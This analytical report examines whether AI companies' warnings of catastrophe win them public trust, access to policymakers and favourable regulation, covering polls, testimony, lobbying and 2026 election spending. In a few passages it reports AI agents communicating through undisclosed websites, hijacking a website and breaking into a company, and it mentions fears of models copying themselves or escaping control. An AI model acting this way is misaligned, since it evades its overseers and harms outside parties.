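Dissatisfaction with government also complicates any such trend. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes an earlier Quinnipiac poll in which 74% said government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69%. These respondents want more public oversight but may also be losing faith that it will come. If government keeps doing little, some of them could eventually settle for promises from companies.

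### Which messages make people act?

Experiments on messages can at least show whether talk of extinction is as powerful as both its users and its critics think. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

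The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers could then score every message by how often people preferred it to the others. Participants couldn't give every message top marks, as they could have if they had rated each one separately.

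Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had a modest effect, and those about existential risk came last. In the detailed results, existential-risk messages ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's summary they came last in every group.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their lives. They concede that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. They also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 extinction statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

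The researchers want the public to press for regulation, including regulation to prevent catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction look like a weak message. But their method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked of the six themes might still persuade many people. They also ran the test eleven months before the warnings of September 2026, and before any swarm of AI agents had broken into another company.

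Later polls suggest that part of the result still holds. In October 2026, 44% of Navigator Research's respondents named safety and security among their two greatest concerns about AI, while 35% named the economy. But the safety and security category combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity, so the poll can't show how many people had extinction in mind. In September, CBS News and Quinnipiac both found that Americans worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI harming people on its own.

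If extinction is a weak message for campaigners, it is also a weak one for companies seeking public support. Developers who only wanted voters' support would do better to promise to protect children. But a message that fails to get people to sign a petition can still affect whom they would put in charge of AI, a question the participants never answered.

### An experiment on the warning itself

Lundgren and Tallberg varied the regulator and measured people's choices, but didn't show anyone a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the message but didn't ask who should regulate. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about existential threats and measured their views of AI's harms. To test whether a developer's warning makes the developer more credible, researchers would have to combine these designs and vary who gives the warning.

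Participants could all read a short article about a new AI model, with chance deciding which version each of them got:

- The article alone.
- The article with a warning from the company's chief executive that future models could cause human extinction.
- The article with the same warning, word for word, from a university scientist who has no ties to the company.
- The article with the chief executive's warning and his proposal that the company choose its own auditors.

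Respondents would then say who should set safety standards, test models, check that companies comply, and be able to stop a release. For each power, they could choose the company, an association of companies, independent experts or a government agency. They would also rate the company's competence and independence separately, because a warning might raise one and lower the other. An executive who describes a danger in detail may seem to know a lot about it but also to have a conflict of interest.

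Suppose 21% of those who read only the article would let the company set the standards. If the figure were 26% after the chief executive's warning and 21% after the scientist's, the executive would have gained credibility by giving the warning himself. If it were 26% after each warning, fear of the danger would be helping the company whoever spoke, so a developer could benefit without saying anything. If it were 16% after the chief executive's warning, the warning would have reduced support for giving the company the authority that critics say it wants. The version with the proposal would show whether people notice when a warning comes with a plan that suits the company.

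Such an experiment would need about 1,100 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 26% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a rise from 21% to 24% would take about 3,000 per group, or 12,000 in all. That is feasible, since the seven-country study was close to that size, but a typical poll of 1,200 people split four ways would probably miss an effect this small.

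The hardest problem would be finding people who hadn't already heard the warnings. By late September 2026, more than two-thirds of Americans had followed the news about them, so another paragraph from a chief executive might have no effect, even if the first warning they read had a large effect. Researchers could run the experiment in countries where fewer people had followed the news, and question participants again two weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

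Studies would also need to include officials, or at least their staff, because senators vote on the law and may seek advice from a chief executive whom voters distrust.

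## Whom do lawmakers and officials turn to for advice?

Voters may distrust AI executives, but legislators and officials can still give those executives power if they rely on them for advice. It is easier to find out who testifies, who gets meetings and who pays for staff than to measure how much officials trust anyone. Such access doesn't prove trust, since a senator may invite an executive in order to challenge him.

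### Seventeen interviews about influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asking how companies influence American policy. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

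The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials toward certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
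| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts or admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money, but also favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Many of the arguments these experts had heard from companies were against regulation, but were not warnings of catastrophe. Companies told officials that America had to win a race with China, that safety rules would hold back innovation, or that open-source software drives economic growth. Some experts worried that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. This is closer to what critics of the warnings describe, because a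 company that publishes such a policy presents itself as both worried and competent.

The former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue about technical details, where they know more than officials do. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. But a company can gain status from its expertise without warning anyone. Another expert described executives who dismiss outside scientists as "old" and claim that the people who build AI know there is nothing to fear.

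Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed rules that shut out competitors. One of the three said developers weren't seeking such rules because they hadn't yet commercialised their products successfully, a reason that no longer applies to Anthropic. Another thought such rules were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, presumably because few newcomers could afford one anyway. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy.

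These are the impressions of a small group whom the researchers did not choose at random. Seeing a list of channels may have prompted people to name ones they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. The number who named a channel also doesn't measure how often it changes a law. Only two of them came from Congress, so most were probably describing officials from the outside. Wei and colleagues deliberately left out ways industry influence might benefit the public.

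### Who testified

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* lists all 21 witnesses at the six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The table sorts them by where they worked and adds the four people who briefed the United Nations Security Council in September 2026.

| Occasion | Technology companies | Universities and research centres | Others |
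|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI, May 2023 | 2 (OpenAI, IBM) | 1 | 0 |
| Principles for regulation | 1 (Anthropic) | 2 | 0 |
| Legislation | 2 (Nvidia, Microsoft) | 1 | 0 |
| Journalism | 0 | 1 | 3 (media industry) |
| Election deepfakes | 3 (Deep Media, Reality Defender, Resemble AI) | 0 | 1 (state official) |
| Insiders' perspectives | 1 (Hugging Face) | 2 | 1 (formerly OpenAI) |
| **All six hearings** | **9** | **7** | **5** |
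| UN Security Council, September 2026 | 3 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face) | 1 | 0 |

Technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses at the hearings, but not a majority. According to the article's text, ten of the sixteen participants came from industry, but that doesn't match the article's own list. Altman and Amodei testified, as did senior executives of Microsoft and Nvidia, although the heads of those two companies played down the danger.

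Altman proposed licences for powerful models at the May hearing, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, so his signature can't explain the invitation. He had written about the danger as early as 2015, but senators probably invited him because OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six months earlier.

The senators seem to have accepted Altman's hopes for AI more readily than other people's fears. Altman told them that AI might help to cure cancer, though current systems couldn't yet do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Two of the witnesses that day, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the letter calling for a pause. Their warnings may have helped to get them invited, but Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

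*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* argues that industry also gave senators the idea that AI is inevitable. One of its examples doesn't support this. Nvidia's chief scientist said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same metaphor at the first.

Later in 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI, only one of them about doomsday scenarios. Altman and Elon Musk attended the first, but so did Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, and union and civil rights leaders. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that Schumer's top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first forum. The personal connection may have helped, but Microsoft was also one of the world's largest companies.

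The British government's summit at Bletchley Park that November is better evidence that the warnings gave AI developers access to policymakers, because its subject was the dangers of the most advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all attended. But the government also invited Meta, Nvidia and IBM, so a company did not have to warn of extinction to take part.

### The Security Council and the White House

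Eleven days after Amodei's September essay, France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said the main aim was to highlight the practical risks of AI losing control in ways that affect international security. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), Bengio would speak first, followed by Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Three of the four briefers came from companies, and none came from a campaign group or a union.

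The officials who responded to the AI executives at the UN did not ask developers to take charge. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The French and Chinese representatives wanted stronger regulatory frameworks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator, saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand" (The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He concluded that governments should develop their own expertise, though a developer could use his sentence to argue for self-regulation. Altman told the council that laboratories in San Francisco couldn't make the most important decisions alone.

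These were public statements, and officials may defer to companies more in private. The UN also had other advisers. The Straits Times notes that the UN secretary-general set up a 39-member advisory body of technology executives, officials and academics in 2023, and that the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel in 2025. The Security Council heard from people who feared AI and people who didn't. Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed it in 2023, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of extinction warnings, briefed it in 2024.

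The day after the 2026 briefing, President Trump gave a dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. The guests included Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Of these four, only Altman had briefed the council. Trump also took advice from people who shared his doubts. Huang, the Nvidia chief, took a call from Trump onstage at a conference and agreed with him that there had been too much alarm about AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. Politicians can choose advisers who already agree with them, so a developer that issues warnings may become closer to a worried government but have less influence over a sceptical one.

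On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists five kinds of group for it to consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, providers of critical infrastructure, and AI companies. The list leaves out universities and independent evaluators. If the force consults only the listed groups, AI companies may supply most of the technical knowledge for the report due 120 days after the announcement.

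### What companies put in writing

Officials also ask for advice in writing. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite and consider public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses submitted 709 of them, more than any other group. These figures exclude more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals.

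Tran and colleagues found that comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This suggests that businesses are not overwhelming officials with technical evidence. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own work too.

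Citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer's most valuable knowledge is about its own unreleased models, which it can describe without citing anything. The business category also included all kinds of companies, not just frontier developers.

Officials may pay attention to a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they did so partly to defend their rules in court.

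### Who pays for the staff

Members of Congress rely on their staff to explain technical subjects, and outside organisations pay for some of those staff. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with existential risk, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the fellowships would draw Congress toward distant dangers and toward licensing rules that suited the leading developers. They also pointed to financial ties, including an investment in Anthropic by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy.

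Defenders of the fellowships replied that Congress badly needed people who understood the technology, and that the fellows worked for the offices that took them on, not for the donors. Both sides could be right, since an honest fellow may give good advice and still pay more attention to the risks that brought them into the field. But that focus would show that donors worried about extinction had gained influence, and developers would benefit only if the fellows' advice favoured them.

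That December, Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also paying for congressional AI fellows. The funding gave Google and Microsoft a connection to Congress that didn't depend on raising fears about AI. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. Critics feared the opposite from Open Philanthropy's fellows, so the effect may depend on who selects the experts and what they believe.

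People also move between companies and government. Some former policymakers later advise or work for large AI companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it under the European Union's AI Act. Others thought such moves weren't yet a major problem in AI, but one expected many more once regulators' decisions could determine whether a company succeeded or failed.

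Some people move from the technology industry into government. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, two of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force previously worked in the industry. Emil Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Scott Kupor was a managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023 that firm promised donations to candidates who opposed what it called "misguided regulatory policy". At least in Kupor's case, the government recruited from a part of the industry that resists alarm about AI.

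### Experts who work for the public

Governments can reduce their dependence on companies by employing experts themselves. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In 2023, President Biden created an American equivalent, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers could voluntarily submit advanced models to it for testing. Officials can ask these bodies whether a developer's claim is plausible.

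These governments built their own institutes, which is evidence that fear of AI can lead officials to seek independent advice. They would have had little reason to do so if the warnings had convinced them that only developers could understand the danger.

But the institutes recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Such recruits bring knowledge that a government would otherwise lack, but they may also share their former colleagues' assumptions. The institutes also have difficulty keeping them. Conrad Stosz, the American centre's former head, now works for the evaluation laboratory Transluce.

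While testing is voluntary, these institutes also need a developer's permission to examine its models, just as outside evaluators do.

### Would the companies have had access anyway?

Large companies in other industries get officials' attention without warning of catastrophe. Tran and colleagues cite research by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found that well-resourced groups, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. Dickinson observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, who in technology are often the dominant companies.

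Figures collected by Wei and colleagues suggest that AI is similar. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year. The number of AI lobbyists in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023. The first major wave of warnings came in 2023, but companies also began widely adopting tools like ChatGPT that year, so either or both could explain the increase.

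Anthropic in 2023 is the best example of warnings helping a company gain lawmakers' attention. It was two years old and much smaller than Microsoft, IBM or Nvidia, yet Amodei testified to the Senate beside two of the world's best-known AI scientists. Other start-ups also had valuable technical knowledge, so his concern about catastrophe probably helped him stand out. By September 2026 Anthropic was worth almost a trillion dollars, and a government planning a meeting on AI would have had good reason to invite it whatever it said about extinction. Warnings may therefore be most helpful to small companies, and to scientists and former employees who have no company behind them.

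Researchers could use the European Commission's register of meetings to test whether warning of extinction gives developers more access to officials. They could compare developers that gave such warnings in 2023 with similar companies that didn't. Suppose the first group had 10 meetings in the year before the warnings and 40 in the year after, while the second group went from 10 to 30. Excitement about AI could explain 20 of the first group's 30 extra meetings, and the warnings might explain the other 10. The true effect could be larger, because a commissioner alarmed by Altman might also meet Meta to ask whether he was right, which would add to the second group's total.

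## What have developers lobbied for while warning of catastrophe?

A company's lobbying requests reveal more about its aims than how often it meets with officials. If a company warned of catastrophe to escape regulation, we would expect it to resist binding rules, but if it warned to shut out rivals, we would expect it to ask for rules that rivals can't easily meet. Since 2023 some developers have resisted rules, some have supported them, and OpenAI has done both.

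### Licences in Washington and a lighter law in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself to other computers, and audits by experts independent of the company and the agency. The other company witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

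Altman's licensing plan would have given government a lot of authority over OpenAI. But a licence is also a barrier to entry, which is where Stigler's theory begins. Altman told the senators that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source developers. Avoiding that would have required a licensing threshold high enough to exempt most of them.

The following month *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. In a paper for EU officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, an earlier relative of the model behind ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. A high-risk classification would have brought strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 placed lighter requirements on general-purpose models.

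OpenAI wrote the paper in September 2022, eight months before Altman testified, which weakens the case of critics who often cite the two together as proof of hypocrisy. Altman's remarks in London in May 2023, the month he testified, are better evidence. He said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't, then took this back within days.

Altman was asking for strict control of models that didn't exist yet and light control of the products OpenAI was selling. Someone who thinks the danger lies in future models could sincerely take that position, though it also put little burden on OpenAI.

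In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, published a fuller plan, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, a requirement that developers register with and report to government, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough. They also acknowledged in print that industry might capture the proposed system, which they would have had little reason to do if they were secretly planning to capture it.

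### How they responded to actual bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the national government should regulate frontier safety and that a state law could drive talent out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too, and Meta said it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported it.

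Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Two of its requests would have reduced the government's powers, by removing a new state agency for frontier models and by preventing the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic requested. In August, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The governor vetoed it.

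Anthropic, the developer best known for its warnings, had asked for a weaker bill and then given it lukewarm support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defended that caution, writing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so early rules might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore asked only for transparency rules requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

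By March 2025 the top AI companies had stopped "begging for regulation and warning of dangers", as Axios (2025) put it, and were talking about growth and beating China. That month Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the White House science office proposals that opened with President Trump's words on America's "global dominance" in AI. OpenAI asked for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government to get relief from state AI laws. Google also asked for preemption, a national law that would override state laws on frontier models.

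Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that Amodei opposed it in the New York Times. He wanted a federal transparency standard, and warned that a ban without one would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

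Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's next bill on frontier AI, in September 2025. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked the governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to European or federal ones. Meta called SB 53 a positive step, but only after it had become law.

Amodei lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. But in June 2025 his co-founder Jack Clark called the bill too broad and worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies, although its sponsor said it covered only large ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when the governor signed an amended version that December. Google and Meta didn't endorse it, and the AI Alliance, a group that Meta founded with IBM, campaigned against it.

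| Company | Date | Warning | Rule requested | Position on the actual bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | Altman signs the extinction statement | Federal licences for the most capable models | Had asked the EU not to class GPT-3 as high-risk |
| OpenAI | 2024–25 | Fewer warnings, more about China | Federal rules and relief from state laws | Opposed SB 1047, didn't endorse SB 53, supported the amended RAISE Act |
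| OpenAI | September 2026 | AI may speed up its own development | Mandatory national rules | Backed four California bills |
| Anthropic | 2023–24 | Amodei testifies about misuse, especially in biology | Testing and auditing | Asked for changes to SB 1047, then gave cautious support |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Amodei says AI is advancing too fast for a ban on state laws | Transparency | Endorsed SB 53, criticised and later supported the RAISE Act |
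| Anthropic | 2026 | Misbehaving AI could take over the internet | Government power to block models | Showed Congress a draft bill of its own |
| Google | 2023–25 | Hassabis signs the extinction statement | Preemption of state laws on frontier models | Opposed SB 1047, didn't endorse the RAISE Act |
| Meta | 2023–25 | None from its leaders in the 2023 statement | Preemption of state laws | Opposed SB 1047, welcomed SB 53 once it was law, didn't endorse the RAISE Act |
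| Nvidia | 2025–26 | None, and Huang says there is too much alarm | One national standard | Huang said state-by-state rules would halt the industry |

### Six days in September

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 put pressure on both leading companies. In a widely shared post, he accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. He wanted a pause in development to keep superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control.

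OpenAI responded first. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports among OpenAI's requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI also wanted developers to pass an evaluation before releasing a model. OpenAI wanted Congress to act by December.

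The timing suited OpenAI. Reuters had just reported that the company's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communications, and company officials had known for weeks that agents had hijacked a German website. Whether or not it fears extinction, such a company has reason to welcome rules, if only to show that it takes the problem seriously.

OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day. It admitted that it had previously declined to back some of them, and NDTV reports that it had lobbied against some. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed a state bill on the grounds that Congress should act, though Congress was doing very little. Now it promised to support state bills until Congress acted. But California's governor signed two of the four bills that same day, so OpenAI's support for those two came too late to influence the legislature.

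Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. He didn't adopt Coxon's demand for a pause. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make each model safe. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
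- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to match the first step. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India notes that neither endorsed the full plan. Miller (2026) adds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a variation of the plan.

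The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that, within three days of the essay, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The article answers with Stigler's theory. But until the rules are written, it isn't safe to assume either that they would ruin the companies, as Trump did, or that they would help them, as Stigler's theory implies.

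### The antitrust waiver

The second step was legally risky because Amodei wanted competitors to discuss joint limits on how fast they improved their products. Under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, such a deal could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection, so Amodei asked for a waiver.

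PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, but reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether it would strengthen the largest ones. Their suspicion was reasonable, because Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would appeal to a company that wants to stop competing as much as to one that fears being overtaken while it runs safety tests.

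According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development. They also said that independent auditors would have to check the laboratories' progress if the government wouldn't regulate.

On 30 November Amodei put more of the job in the government's hands. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law:

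- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies that government licenses, would test models and audit developers, and the authorities could block a dangerous model.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency in charge could extend the wait.
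- The authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

None of the five is an antitrust waiver, since competitors don't need to agree on a pace that an agency sets.

Anthropic took some steps alone. It postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. It also began testing a 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require this kind of wait, but the minimum he suggested is more than four times as long. The shorter wait makes sense if a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but it means Anthropic has so far accepted a small part of the burden it wants the law to impose on everyone.

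Altman and Brockman's statement of the same day was less specific. They wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI has started to publish its own scores and says that its September pause in training put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The statement describes developers working together on common standards and leaves "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

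### Who would get which powers?

The proposals divide regulatory authority in different ways.

| Proposal | Government | Outside evaluators | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Sets standards, grants and withdraws licences | Audit models | Apply for licences and comply |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Enforces standards, perhaps through licences | Examine models | Help to write standards, assess their own risks |
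| Anthropic, June 2026 | Authorises testers, blocks or reverses releases | Test for four kinds of risk | Write their own safety frameworks, hire an evaluator |
| OpenAI, 9 September 2026 | Sets mandatory rules | Assess the most advanced models | Report serious incidents |
| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Requires evaluators, permits companies to coordinate | Verify that companies keep their commitments | Agree on standards and limits to the pace |
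| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Sets thresholds, blocks training, internal use or release | Test and audit under government licence | Assess risks, disclose serious incidents |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Left open | Left open | Work together on common standards |

Anthropic asked for stronger regulation as 2026 went on. In June Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block their release, but only over cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could worsen the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. By November he wanted the government to be able to stop training and internal use as well. If Congress passed the November proposal, Anthropic could no longer decide alone whether to build its next model.

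The June framework left more decisions to developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they would publish their own safety frameworks, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also hire at least one independent evaluator, so a company might still choose who examines it.

The second step of Amodei's September plan would have given companies the most authority, because they would have agreed on the standards and the limits. It also required the least from Congress beyond permission. If Congress had wanted to look active without creating a regulator, it could have granted the waiver and done nothing else.

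### Lobbying and election money

When California was debating SB 1047, the developers that warned of catastrophe spent little on federal lobbying. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic spent $280,000 and then $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, roughly ten times as much as the two combined, and Nvidia spent $640,000. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending around $3 million.

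These filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took, so they don't show whether it opposed safety rules. Meta's total also covers matters such as privacy and children's safety, and none of the totals includes money spent lobbying state legislatures.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the main committees state their goals. In 2025 both sides of the debate over AI regulation set up super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants one national approach to AI instead of separate state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the group's funding at $125 million, from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter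 oversight. Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

Meta set up its own political committees. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to put $20 million into one for California and $45 million into another for state politics more widely. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) says the larger committee aimed partly to counter state regulation of AI. Nvidia had no committee of its own.

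NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results for the November 2026 midterms, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

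Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in riskier races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the South Carolina Senate race, and that the Republican incumbent lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

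Its best-known success was against Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. One of its advertisements said his approach to regulation would "crush innovation", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. He lost his primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him.

Two candidates Public First supported also won seats in Congress: Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both might have won without its help, since Democrats did well across the country and two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The two networks also did little in the races that either might have tipped. An Intercept analysis, summarised shortly before the election by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for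 Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Brockman's donations are the clearest case of a leader at a company that warns of catastrophe funding opponents of AI regulation. He gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which helped defeat the sponsor of a law that OpenAI's policy agenda now names as a model for other states. He backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and by the end of November he and Altman were calling for limits on superintelligence. The money was his own rather than OpenAI's, and he may have changed his mind, but in the first half of 2026 his donations worked against his company's stated policy.

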